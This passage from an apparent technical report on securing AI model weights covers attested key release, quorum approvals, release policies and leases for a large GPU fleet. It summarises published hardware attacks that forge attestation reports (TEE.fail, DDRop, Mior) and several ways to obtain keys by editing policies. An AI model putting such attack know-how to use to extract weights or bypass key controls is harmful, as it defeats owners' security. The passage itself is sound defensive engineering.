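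This is close to what a large cluster needs, because a company can authorize a program once and let it run. But even if servers keep their keys through restarts, the example fleet needs 2,008 releases a day, or about 365,000 between audits. If an intruder added a program to the authorized list just after an audit, the next audit might catch it far too late.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorize an operation on model weights, and one of them must be a custodian who has passed special vetting. Anthropic does not specify whether any colleague can give the second approval.

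For machines, the effect depends on what counts as an operation. If every key release counts, a custodian in the example fleet would have to approve one every 43 seconds, day and night, and 2,048 at once after a power fault that stops the training job. If the custodian instead authorizes a whole job or a release policy, the workload is manageable, but software must then decide whether the authorization covers each machine that requests a key.

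## How does a machine obtain a key with no person present?

A key service can release a key automatically if the requesting machine's attestation satisfies the release policy. This is called attested release, and the check takes about a second. It depends on signed processor reports, and since October 2025 researchers have published several ways to fake them.

### One release, step by step

The sequence below combines NVIDIA's reference design with the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which explains how the data key travels. The machine is an inference replica that has just started.

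1. The cluster's scheduler picks a server, which starts the approved software in a confidential virtual machine. This is a trusted execution environment with encrypted memory that even the hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, cannot read.
2. A program inside the virtual machine creates a temporary public key and the matching private key, which stays in the protected memory.
3. The verifier, the part of the key service that checks evidence, sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
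4. The program obtains a signed report from the processor. The report contains the measurements, the nonce, and the public key or a hash of it.
5. The program passes the nonce to the GPU, which returns its own signed report on its firmware and settings.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the approved values.
7. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the public key from the processor's report, and sends it back.
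8. The program recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an earlier valid report, because that report contains a different nonce. The public key protects the reply, which travels through host software and network equipment that an attacker may control. If the host substitutes its own public key, the signature on the report no longer matches.

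In step 8, the weights are readable in both the virtual machine and the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter design in which the key service releases the key directly to the GPU and the processor only forwards encrypted data. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs cannot operate this independently of the processor because their memory isolation relies on its protected environment.

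NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also prohibits putting the key in Kubernetes Secrets, where the cluster's scheduling software normally stores passwords, or in any storage that the host can read. The service must log each release without recording the key.

### The release condition

Eight tests make up the release policy, and a machine has to pass all of them:

**release = signed AND fresh AND approved AND current AND locked AND paired AND addressed AND entitled**

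| Term | True when | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| signed | Genuine hardware signed the reports | Software that imitates a protected machine |
| fresh | The reports contain the verifier's nonce | Reuse of an old report |
| approved | Every measurement is on the list for this key | Altered software |
| current | The firmware is up to date and the manufacturer has not revoked the certificates | Machines with known flaws or stolen signing keys |
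| locked | Debugging is off | Reading the memory with debugging tools |
| paired | The GPUs belong to the virtual machine that sent the request | Evidence borrowed from another computer's GPU |
| addressed | The reply uses the public key in the signed report | Interception of the data key |
| entitled | The requester's identity may have this key | One approved service obtaining another's model |

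The last term appears in NVIDIA's version of the flow for virtual machines, where the key service confirms the requester's identity as well as the verifier's result.

The "approved" list needs the most upkeep. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can start an old software version with a known flaw. If that version is still on the list, it passes the check and receives the key, and the attacker then uses the flaw to read the weights. Each security update therefore requires adding the new version to the list and removing the old one. The removal is easy to forget because the system keeps working without it.

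Owners also have to accept some approved values without being able to check them. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS describes tests on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. CENSUS rebuilt the operating system image and matched some of its measurements. But Google had not published the source code of the virtual machine's firmware, and Intel offered no way to rebuild the module that runs TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines. Owners therefore cannot confirm what these parts do, even though the verifier can confirm that they have not changed.

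### When a strict policy refuses honest machines

AND joins the terms, so the service refuses the request if any term fails. NVIDIA requires the service to "fail closed", meaning it also refuses when evidence is missing or does not match.

The "current" term causes the most trouble in practice. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service that releases the key that decrypts a small private add-on for a public model. Their cloud provider's machines reported the status "OutOfDate", so a strict policy would have refused every one. The researchers accepted that status and kept the other checks, including those for revoked certificates and debugging. This is harmless in an experiment, but a company that makes the same exception for valuable weights may release them to machines with publicly known flaws.

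Intel recommends grace periods after security updates, because marking all unpatched machines as out of date at once could deny service to a large share of users. This helps keep services available, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws. Setting the grace period is part of the policy role because it determines how long a known flaw is acceptable.

Failing closed also means no new server can start while the key service is unreachable. CENSUS describes an alternative for encrypted storage, in which a virtual machine creates its own key and a virtual security chip ties that key to the machine's measured state. After a restart, the machine can recover the key without contacting any other system. But the owner can't revoke the key, even after discovering an intrusion. For valuable weights the key service seems the better choice, since the owner can at least stop future releases.

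### Jobs that span many GPUs and servers

The "paired" term is hard to check. _PAL*M_ (2026), a design for proving facts about model training or inference, treats the GPU as untrusted by default because an attacker may control the hypervisor that assigns it. The virtual machine has to obtain the GPU's report itself. _C8s_ (2026), a design for confidential clusters, includes the GPU's evidence in one combined report for the server.

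A shared nonce does not prove that the processor and GPU are in the same machine, because a malicious program could forward the nonce to a GPU in another building. Verifying that link depends on the measured software in the virtual machine, which opens an encrypted session with its own GPU and submits only that GPU's report. So if the processor's evidence is false, the GPU's evidence provides little assurance either.

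In April 2025, the combined check did not work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS had to link the processor and GPU checks manually. It put a hash of the server's certificate in the processor's report, then requested the GPU's evidence only over a connection that used this certificate. CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers its firmware but not the driver, the program through which the virtual machine controls the GPU. A malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted session, so the processor's measurements have to cover the driver.

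The GPUs in one job also exchange parts of the model and intermediate results. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left such links out of their 2025 paper, while Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on every link between chips. The ordinary network between servers needs its own protection, and C8s protects it with encrypted connections tied to attestation.

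A full start of the example training job involves 2,048 processor reports and 16,384 GPU reports, so even rare false refusals matter. If each server has a 0.1% chance of failing the check, perhaps because someone missed a firmware update, the chance that at least one of the 2,048 fails is 1 − 0.999^2,048, or about 87%. The operator needs spare servers that have already passed, or the job will often wait for one machine.

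When a server fails during the job, its replacement goes through the same checks and receives the data key. It then joins the other 2,047 servers, which may send it the current weights from memory without involving the key service. The running servers therefore need a way to verify that a new server has passed attestation, such as a certificate that the key service issues only after a successful check. They should also reject the failed server if it reboots and tries to rejoin.

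### Telling one copy from another

Two virtual machines that start from the same image have the same measurements. The example fleet's 500 replicas should look identical to the verifier, so a 501st that nobody ordered would also pass its check.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives each virtual machine its own identity. When a confidential virtual machine is about to run, its identifier goes into an extension of the release policy. Once the virtual machine and its GPUs have submitted valid reports, the attestation service marks them as attested. Only one running virtual machine can hold a given identity, which the researchers call the singleton property. A second copy can present the same measurements but can't claim an identity that is already in use.

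To enforce the singleton property, the service must keep a record of the identities it has accepted, whereas the other tests need only the current request and a list. A restarted virtual machine needs either a new identity or a reliable way to release its old one. In a cluster with thousands of restarts a day, a program will have to register these identities. An intruder who controls that program can register 50 new identities and start 50 replicas, all of which pass the singleton test. The owner therefore still needs a separate limit on the number of identities, because the singleton property limits only the copies per identity.

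### How long the check takes

Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations on a server with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H200 GPU. Collecting the evidence, checking it and returning the result took 1.16 seconds on average. A separate check of the application added about 0.015 seconds.

A production system would probably be somewhat slower. The verifier ran on the same server, which removed network delays, and Intel's certificates were already stored there. The processor was a pre-production model, so the researchers had to skip one step that verifies its signature. They also skipped GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise. The timing ends at the attestation result and excludes key release. A server with eight GPUs also has more evidence to collect.

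Even if the whole process took ten seconds, it would add little to the 136 seconds that one of Meta's replicas takes to start. By comparison, three human approvals took 7.8 minutes on average in the earlier example.

These measurements do not show how many requests a verifier can handle at once. As a rough estimate, a verifier that handled one request at a time, at 1.16 seconds each, could complete about 74,000 a day, four times the 18,384 releases that the example fleet needs when every start requires a key. After a power fault, with 2,048 training servers and 500 replicas waiting, the last machine would get its answer after 49 minutes, or after about five minutes with ten verifiers working in parallel. Real verifiers should be faster, because machines collect their evidence at the same time.

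Preparing a machine can take much longer than attesting it. CENSUS needed about 20 minutes to set up its test machine, including installing drivers. Protected mode also slows the model while it runs. In tests by Schambach and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 35% to 74% longer between output tokens than on an unprotected machine. The slowdown was largest for small batches of requests, because the system has to encrypt and copy all data that passes between processor and GPU.

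### What a successful check leaves open

A successful check shows that approved software started on genuine hardware with the required settings, and that only this software can open the reply. It does not show whether the operator intended the launch. If an intruder takes over the scheduler and starts 50 extra replicas of the approved software, all of them receive the key. The intruder does not get the weights directly, but can use the model through these replicas and search 50 more machines for a flaw.

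The check also does not identify who requested the key. The "entitled" term refers to the program's identity, which is the same whether an engineer, an intruder or an AI agent caused it to run.

The check also does not reliably establish where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can divert the connection so that a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. A key service that sends keys over such a connection could be vulnerable to the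 same attack.

Another gap, which Schambach and colleagues point out, is that an administrator of the cluster's scheduling software can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and read its data. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator is already inside the virtual machine. Their design therefore releases the key to the measured application instead of the whole virtual machine, and disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

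Approved software can also leak weights without any change to its code. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines operations that are harmless on their own. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs. One may copy a block of memory, and another may send results to the processor. The model needs both, but a host that controls their order could make the first copy weights and the second send them out.

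According to the draft, current implementations have no mechanism to prevent this. It suggests two remedies. The GPU's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Developers could also merge the small programs into larger ones and verify that the larger programs leak nothing. This approach would not depend on the chip maker, but it might make the software more complex. The draft also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the protected part of the network, in case the other measures fail.

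### How researchers have faked the evidence

All eight tests depend on accurate reports from the processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server and control of its operating system can make those reports unreliable. They built a device for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment, that records the traffic between a processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

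The researchers extracted a key from fully updated Intel machines. The key certifies attestation reports, so they could then sign a report for any software on any computer, even one with no protected environment. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, which defeats the "paired" test without breaking the GPU's signature.

In its official response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, cannot fix the memory encryption of existing chips. The companies' position matches their documentation, but it is awkward for a technology that cloud services sell as protection from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the hardware.

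Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject the forged reports that the researchers' public demonstration program produced. A verifier that uses an old saved copy of the list, such as the sample tool supplied with the demonstration, still accepts them. The "current" test therefore depends on how recently the verifier downloaded the list.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reports a cheaper attack, with parts that cost $159. The attacker must control the host's software and make one brief visit to install a small circuit board. The rest of the attack is done in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed the false report, so the attacker does not need to steal a signing key. The researchers say an attacker could get the necessary access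 through data-centre technicians, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion.

The board would also be hard to notice. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks on this type of memory had to slow it down, but DDRop works at full speed.

Other attacks need no visit to the data centre. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attacker extracts the secret by running code on outdated firmware, and can then use it to forge reports for any firmware version. This undermines the "current" test, because a compromised machine can send a forged report showing the latest update. An owner may have to refuse the whole processor generation or accept only individual chips with a trustworthy history.

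XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP protected virtual machines. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and also needs a device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers made a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one. They tested one recent processor, and a related attack that read and changed a protected machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts.

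AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted, so its design should stop Mior. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 12 and planned to supply server makers with the platform update in December. Operators have to wait for their server maker's version, and until they install it, a policy that accepts their machines is accepting machines with the flaw.

The same article covers Skyfall, an attack that steals secrets rather than faking reports. Researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected test machine, although they had modified its kernel to make the key easier to capture. A data key for model weights would be a similar target, even after a legitimate release.

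An attacker needs only one successful forgery to obtain a data key from a key service. The service encrypts the data key to a public key whose private half the attacker holds, and an attacker who also has the encrypted weights can then decrypt them. The log records an ordinary release, one of about 2,000 that day in the example fleet. Revoking the signing key afterwards only prevents later releases.

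Chuang and colleagues describe two defences, which some blockchain projects were already adopting. The first verifies that the machine is in a secure cloud environment. The second, which is stricter, lists the individual processors allowed to receive secrets, and so adds a ninth term, "known", to the release condition.

If keys are released only to listed machines, an attacker has to compromise one of the few thousand processors in the owner's data centres, rather than buy any accepted processor, extract its key at home and forge reports from there. The list does little against an insider at those data centres, who can use DDRop or Mior to fake reports on a listed machine. It changes only when hardware arrives or leaves, so people can check each addition without delaying restarts.

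## Do people approve a job, a deployment, a key or a rule?

People cannot approve 18,384 key releases a day, but they can approve a job, a software deployment, a whole key or the release policy in advance and let the key service handle the releases that follow. What they approve determines how many requests they get and what a thief gains by deceiving them once.

### Five statements to sign

In these examples, K is the data key for one model and W is the wrapping key that protects K. An approval for a single release covers one machine at one moment:

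> Give K once to server 417, which sent the attached attestation report.

The key service checks the report, sends K and marks the approval as used. Thales, which sells key-management products, documents a quorum of this kind. The requester activates a request and can add a reason, and then the approvers vote. A single vote against the request is enough to reject it. After the operation, the request moves to a final state called "executed".

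One wrongful approval can still expose the whole model, because K decrypts every copy of the model's files and a thief needs to receive it on only one machine. The thief gains much less if the key service also requires approved software, because K then stays in protected memory and the thief has to find a flaw to reach it.

An approval for a job covers all of the job's restarts:

> Give K to any server that the scheduler assigns to training job 31, every time it starts, until the job ends.

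When a server fails at 3 a.m., the scheduler assigns a replacement and confirms that it belongs to job 31. The key service then releases K after the usual attestation check. A job approval shows that someone ordered the launch, which attestation cannot do. But the key service depends on the scheduler, and an intruder in the scheduler can add servers to a genuine job without a new approval. A thief who gets the approvers to accept a false job can use its machines for weeks. The danger is greatest if researchers can run their own unmeasured scripts inside a job, since a few lines of code could copy the weights to an output file.

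An approval for a deployment names the software and its settings:

> Give K to any machine that runs the image with hash 9f2c… and the configuration with hash 41d7….

Any number of machines can then obtain K without further approval. If the approvers accept a thief's malicious image, the thief needs no flaw in the hardware, because the image can read the weights and send them out while passing every attestation check. The image may not look malicious. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of the confidential-computing company OPAQUE warns that attestation does not remove an export function from approved software.

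Deployment approvals can be rare. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the program that loads and runs a model can be generic, so one image of it serves many models and seldom changes. A flaw in that image then exposes all of those models.

An approval for a key covers everything the key unlocks:

> The inference service may use wrapping key W.

The key service will unwrap any data key that W protects, including data keys created after the approval. A thief with this permission gets the current model and every later version encrypted under W. Giving each model its own wrapping key limits the loss.

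Finally, people can approve the release policy:

> From now on, release keys according to the attached policy, version 12.

The policy can set which tests a machine must pass, which keys each service may have and who may approve deployments. A thief who slips one clause into a new version of the policy can obtain every key the key-release service holds and remove the need for further approvals.

Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* gives examples of such a text, a short file that names an attestation service to trust and lists claims that must match. In the first example, one claim identifies who signed the software. A policy that relied on this claim alone would release the key to any software with the right signature, so whoever holds the signing key could approve deployments without consulting anyone.

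In many systems, approving a deployment is a small policy change, because the approvers add a hash to a list in the policy. Each added hash admits one version of the software, whereas edits to the rest of the policy can change who may add hashes.

### How often the example fleet would ask

The table applies the five options to the example fleet and counts each inference replica as one machine. It assumes that every start needs a key and the training job and the inference service each run for eight weeks on one job approval. Engineers release two training images and one inference image a week. One wrapping key protects both models and needs a new approval each year, and the company changes its policy once a month.

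| What people approve | Decisions a day | Machines that one decision reaches | Time until the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single release | 18,384 | 1 | 4.7 seconds on average |
| Job | 0.04 | 2,048 for training, 500 for inference | 8 weeks for each job |
| Deployment | 0.43 | 2,048 for training, 500 for inference | 3.5 days for training, 7 for inference |
| Key | 0.003 | 2,548 | A year |
| Release policy | 0.03 | 2,548 | A month |

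If each decision needs three approvers, single releases require 55,152 votes a day, while deployments require nine a week.

The job figure depends heavily on how the company works. The example fleet has one huge training job, but if researchers also started 200 small jobs a day, the approvers would have to cast 600 more votes a day, which would take ten hours at one minute each. Deployments could also be more frequent. ByteDance's engineers changed the code or data of one training job about once a day. At that rate, the example fleet would need eight deployment decisions a week instead of three if each change required a new image.

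The machine counts assume honest use. A deployment approval specifies the software but not the machines, so it would also cover a copy running in someone else's building unless the policy lists the permitted processors.

The policy can require both a job approval and a deployment approval, so that a server gets the key only if it runs approved software and belongs to a job that somebody ordered. The example fleet would then need 26 decisions in eight weeks. This looks like the best trade-off in the table, because it makes both checks and still lets servers restart at any hour.

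### One edit to the policy

That combination fails if an attacker can edit the policy. In the earlier example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker with a stolen Amazon administrator account edits the key's policy and then has the key service decrypt the data key.

The service applies its policy correctly throughout. No approver receives a request, and no server in the cluster takes part, so the attacker never has to pass an attestation check.

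The edit can be very small. Anjuna, another confidential-computing company, offers a command-line tool that changes such Amazon policies. It looks for a statement that lets a named server role decrypt only if the attestation contains a particular measurement. An attacker could replace that measurement with one from their own software, or add a second statement with no condition. Amazon's service grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none forbids it, so the second statement would work even if the original stayed in place. A reviewer who checked only the original statement would find nothing wrong.

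Some attacks work without changing the policy's text. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a flow in which a separate service supplies the "known-good" measurements. If the policy only requires a match with those measurements, anyone who can write to that service can decide which software passes. An attacker who controls the approvers' accounts or a trusted signing key can achieve a similar effect. NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not protect against.

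Running a custom key service on the owner's own machine removes cloud administrators' control over the policy, but the owner's administrators can still edit it, and so can anyone who steals their accounts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this setup eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong.

### Systems that put the rules to a vote

Several systems let people approve the rules and leave individual key releases to machines. Two of these, MarbleRun and Contrast, are products of the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is software for services that several parties govern together. dstack, developed at Phala Network, releases keys according to rules on a blockchain. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a draft standard for running a developer's model on a customer's machines.

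| System | Who approves a change | The text they approve | What one person can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarbleRun | Every user with the update role | The complete new manifest | Raise the minimum version of a program |
| Contrast | One holder of a trusted owner key | The complete new manifest | Replace the manifest |
| CCF | A majority of members, under the sample rules | A list of named actions | Withdraw their own open proposal |
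| dstack | One administrator, unless the owner sets up a group | A hash of the software and settings | Add any hash, unless the owner sets up a group |
| WCM | The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service | A manifest that names the weights and the approved software | Possibly switch manifests, if they administer the key service |

A MarbleRun manifest is a file that lists the permitted programs, users and roles. In an example from Edgeless Systems' *Updating a manifest*, Alice uploads a new manifest, and Bob retrieves it, checks it and uploads an identical copy. MarbleRun then applies the change. Bob's upload proves only that he had the file, although the manual describes it as proof that he knows the manifest and agrees with it.

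All users with the update role have to agree, so one absent person can block a change. Either user can also cancel it. The procedure is available only in the paid Enterprise edition. A user with a different role can raise a program's minimum version without anyone else's agreement, which blocks older versions without allowing any new software.

The manual's sample manifest contains two settings that a reviewer has to catch. It identifies one program by an exact hash but another by its signer and minimum version, so newer versions of the second program need no vote. A single word also allows debugging of the second program, which in a real manifest could let an administrator read the program's memory.

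Contrast requires only one trusted owner key to replace the manifest, according to Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update*, which documents a forthcoming version. The owner can keep that key in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them, and could require a quorum to operate it. When the owner signs a change this way, the signature covers the new manifest and a hash of the manifest's history, so an attacker can't reuse an old signature to restore an old manifest.

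In CCF, any member can make a proposal, and each member can vote on it once. A program called the constitution determines when a proposal has enough votes. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* uses a sample constitution in which two votes out of three are enough. The votes are small programs too. One sample vote accepts a proposal to renew a server's certificate only if the new certificate lasts no more than 365 days, while another accepts the proposal regardless of its contents.

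The manual's examples concern members, users and servers, but the owner of a key service built on CCF could put the service's release policy to the same kind of vote. The owner should use CCF's option to tie each proposal to one service. Otherwise someone could resubmit a lenient policy from a test cluster to the production cluster under the original proposer's signature, although the production cluster's members would still have to vote for it.

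dstack puts the list of approved software in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe an upgrade that needs several signatures. Developers submit the hash of the new version to a contract, and designated people, such as core developers and security auditors, sign it. Anyone can see each signature. When enough people have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list and the key service starts giving keys to machines that run the new version.

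However, the group is optional. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* says that without one, a single administrator makes changes that take effect immediately. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* lists three arrangements: a single administrator, a waiting period, and a group combined with a waiting period. It recommends the last for production. A company can therefore truthfully say that public contracts govern its keys even when one employee controls those contracts.

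dstack can also restrict keys to listed machines. Phala explains that the owner has to approve a new machine's identifier before the machine can receive keys. The example training job replaces about eight servers a day, so its owner would want to approve spare servers in advance.

When two groups control separate approval lists, one may still be able to bypass the other. Lit Protocol, which uses dstack, has its own signers control the list of application versions, while a separate group under Phala's control manages the list of operating-system images. Neither group can edit the other's list. But Zhou and colleagues explain that each software layer measures the next, and the operating system measures the application. A malicious operating system could therefore report the hash of Lit's approved application while running something else. In principle, Phala's group could bypass Lit's by approving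 such an image.

Of these systems, WCM is the most closely related to protecting model weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE released it as a developer preview for AI companies whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. The builder and the custodian both sign the manifest, and the key service, or broker, follows it.

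Siddique tested the example program with simulated evidence for two machines. The broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The broker also accepts only the manifest its operator fixed in advance, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting a different manifest with valid signatures. The operator's setting is therefore as important as the signatures. Agentic AI Foundation says the custodian runs the broker, so a dishonest custodian acting alone might be able to select another manifest unless something else protects that setting.

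The public test suite is a limited test of security. All 91 tests use synthetic evidence, and none verifies a GPU's signature. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers.

### What a quorum on changes costs

A vote on policy changes is useful only if administrators can't skip it. Turnkey, which hosts applications in trusted execution environments, describes one solution in *Manifest sets and share sets*. Software inside the environment checks the signatures on an application's manifest and refuses to start the application if there are too few, so an administrator of the surrounding servers can't bypass the vote. The manifest also lists the approvers and the required number of signatures, which lets reviewers see if someone has lowered that number.

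Turnkey separates this vote from custody of the application's long-lived key. In its example, two of three engineers must approve the software, and two of three security employees must then contribute their key shares. The share holders' tool first checks that the machine is running a manifest the engineers approved. An attacker who takes over one engineer's laptop can't deploy new software. But the share holders have to contribute their shares whenever an environment starts. In the example fleet, that would again mean 18,384 requests a day, so programs would have to hold the shares instead of people.

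Phala's *Multisig and Governance* estimates that group approval makes an urgent software fix take minutes to hours instead of seconds. The old version keeps running in the meantime, so the delay does little harm to planned releases. It matters more when a bug has stopped a training job. If three of five approvers must approve a fix for the example job, the average wait of 7.8 minutes wastes about 2,140 GPU-hours, which a company could tolerate occasionally.

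A quorum can also lock out the owner. If the administrator of a dstack application transfers control to a mistyped address, nobody can update the application again. Phala advises testing the whole procedure on a disposable application first.

For production systems, Phala suggests five to seven signers from at least two organisations, with a threshold such as four of six. It also suggests waiting 24 to 72 hours between approving a change and putting it into effect, so that others can notice a suspicious change. The waiting period also applies to removals, even in an emergency, which Phala says keeps every change open to review.

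For model weights, waiting 48 hours to remove a software version from the list seems to be a mistake. If engineers found a serious flaw in the version that the whole example fleet was running, the wait would allow another 36,768 key releases to it. Removing a version cannot give anyone a key, so it needs less protection than adding one. MarbleRun's approach is better, because one person can raise the minimum version immediately. That person could also stop new servers from starting, by mistake or on purpose, but a company can recover from an outage, unlike a theft of its weights.

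Edgeless Systems notes that programs already running under an old manifest continue until someone restarts them, so removing a program from the list affects only later starts. After discovering a serious problem, the operator has to restart the affected servers as well as change the list.

### Connecting the hash to the source code

Reviewers read source code, but they sign the hash of an image built from it. If an attacker controls the build machine, honest reviewers can read harmless code and then approve the hash of a malicious image.

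A reproducible build closes this gap because the same source code always produces exactly the same bytes. One person builds the image and publishes its hash. A second person builds it separately, compares the hashes and discards the extra copy. If an attacker controls only one of the two build machines and alters the image there, the hashes will not match.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the build into three steps, all of which have to be reproducible: compiling the program, assembling it into a container image with the other software it needs, and packaging the result for the protected environment. If the build isn't reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source code, or rely on an image that an independent group has already checked.

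The second build need not delay a release much, since it can run at the same time as the first. Most of the work is in making the two builds identical. Ordinary build tools insert the current time or download the newest version of a library, and engineers have to remove every such difference. Zhou and colleagues say the specialised tools and scripts add significant complexity. They use a reproducible build for dstack's operating system, but a different method that they consider more practical for its key service and network gateway.

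Two matching builds can still be malicious if the builders use the same corrupted compiler. Owners also can't rebuild software whose source code they don't have, such as the Google Cloud virtual machine firmware that CENSUS couldn't check.

Calimero Network's *Policy Management* describes a faster way to fill the list. A program starts a temporary copy of the key service, reads the measurements from its attestation report and writes them to a file of candidates for the release policy. This avoids copying errors, but if an attacker tampered with the image beforehand, the file will contain the tampered version's measurements. Comparing them with measurements from a second build of the source code would reveal the difference.

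According to Phala, the approved hash in dstack covers a settings file that names each software image, so changing an image's version label in that file requires a new approval. But a label such as "latest" can later point to different software without changing the file or its hash. The file should therefore name each image by the image's own hash.

### Public logs and waiting periods

A quorum doesn't help if its members collude or if an attacker steals enough of their signing keys. Outsiders may then never learn that anything changed. *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a design on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, argues that requiring more signatures cannot solve this problem for software that runs outside a blockchain. The design requires every change in who may receive a key to start with a public entry on the blockchain.

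Other public logs don't need a blockchain. A transparency log accepts new entries, but its operator cannot quietly alter or delete old ones. The documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a tool for signing AI models, explains how to record signatures in Sigstore's public log. Developers should watch that log for uses of their identity that they don't recognise. If a signature dates from a night when nobody was working, someone has probably stolen the means to sign.

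The same method could work for a release policy. The key service would accept a new hash only with proof that the hash is in the log, so an attacker couldn't approve malicious software without leaving a public trace. The log entry doesn't need to contain source code, but competitors could see how often the company releases software. A company that wants to hide this could use a private log, as long as the administrators who can edit the policy can't also edit the log.

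Writing a log entry adds little delay, but an entry alone doesn't prevent a theft, because a machine can obtain a data key about a second after the policy changes, long before anyone reads the log. The log can prevent a theft only if the key service waits before applying a change and someone checks the entries during that time. With a 48-hour wait, every new training image in the example fleet would arrive two days late.

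Engineers will find the wait hard to accept when a bug has stopped 16,384 GPUs, and they will ask for an emergency procedure that skips it. An attacker would use the same procedure, so it should need more approvers than an ordinary change. For example, a change that takes effect after 48 hours could need approval from three of five people, while one that takes effect immediately could need all five. With the response times from the earlier example, getting all five approvals takes 22.8 minutes on average if everyone is awake.

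## How can one approval cover many machines without becoming permanent?

An approval for a job or a deployment covers thousands of later key releases. Without limits, it stays valid long after the job has ended and the approvers have forgotten it. Approvers can set an end date, a maximum number of releases and a maximum number of machines, and the key service can check these limits at every request.

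### Limits that an approval can contain

A limited approval for one training job might read:

> Give K to servers that the scheduler assigns to training job 31, if they run the image with hash 9f2c… in data centre A. Allow at most 229,376 releases in total and at most 2,056 machines at once. Release K only from 2 p.m. on Tuesday 2 March until 2 p.m. on Tuesday 16 March.

The end date makes this approval a lease, which is permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. The total of 229,376 is its release budget. The approvers have to sign the whole text, including the limits, because otherwise an attacker could raise them.

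The image hash restricts the approval to one version of the software. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* likewise requires a new approval for each changed version. But the old version stays approved, so the end date is still necessary.

An approval could also set a time window, such as weekdays from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. This suits experiments that researchers start by hand, but not a training job that may restart at any hour.

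Limiting an approval to a site requires a reliable way to tell where a machine is, and attestation does not provide one. In *Beyond Attestation*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, independent inventor Das (2026) warns that routing information that can change may not be enough to identify a recipient. A list of permitted processors works better, if the owner records which data centre each one is in.

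Owners should also test whether an end date has any effect. According to HashiCorp's *Effect on Vault Auto unseal when Azure Key Vault has Expired Key*, Microsoft's key service still decrypts with an expired key version, so HashiCorp's program for storing secrets can still use that version to unlock itself.

### The release check

The pseudocode below applies these limits. Here k is the number of approvers needed, and each machine gets its own one-hour lease within the job's 14-day lease.

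```
release(request, approval):
    if count_distinct_valid_signatures(approval) < k: refuse
    if not attestation_passes(request, approval.image): refuse
    if request.job != approval.job: refuse
    if request.site != approval.site: refuse

    begin indivisible step
        now = trusted_clock()
        s = read_record(approval)
        remove machines with expired leases from s.holders
        if s.revoked: refuse
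        if now < approval.start or now >= approval.end: refuse
        if s.used >= approval.release_budget: refuse
        if request.machine not in s.holders
           and size(s.holders) >= approval.machine_cap: refuse
        s.used = s.used + 1
        s.holders[request.machine] = min(now + 1 hour, approval.end)
        save s and log the release
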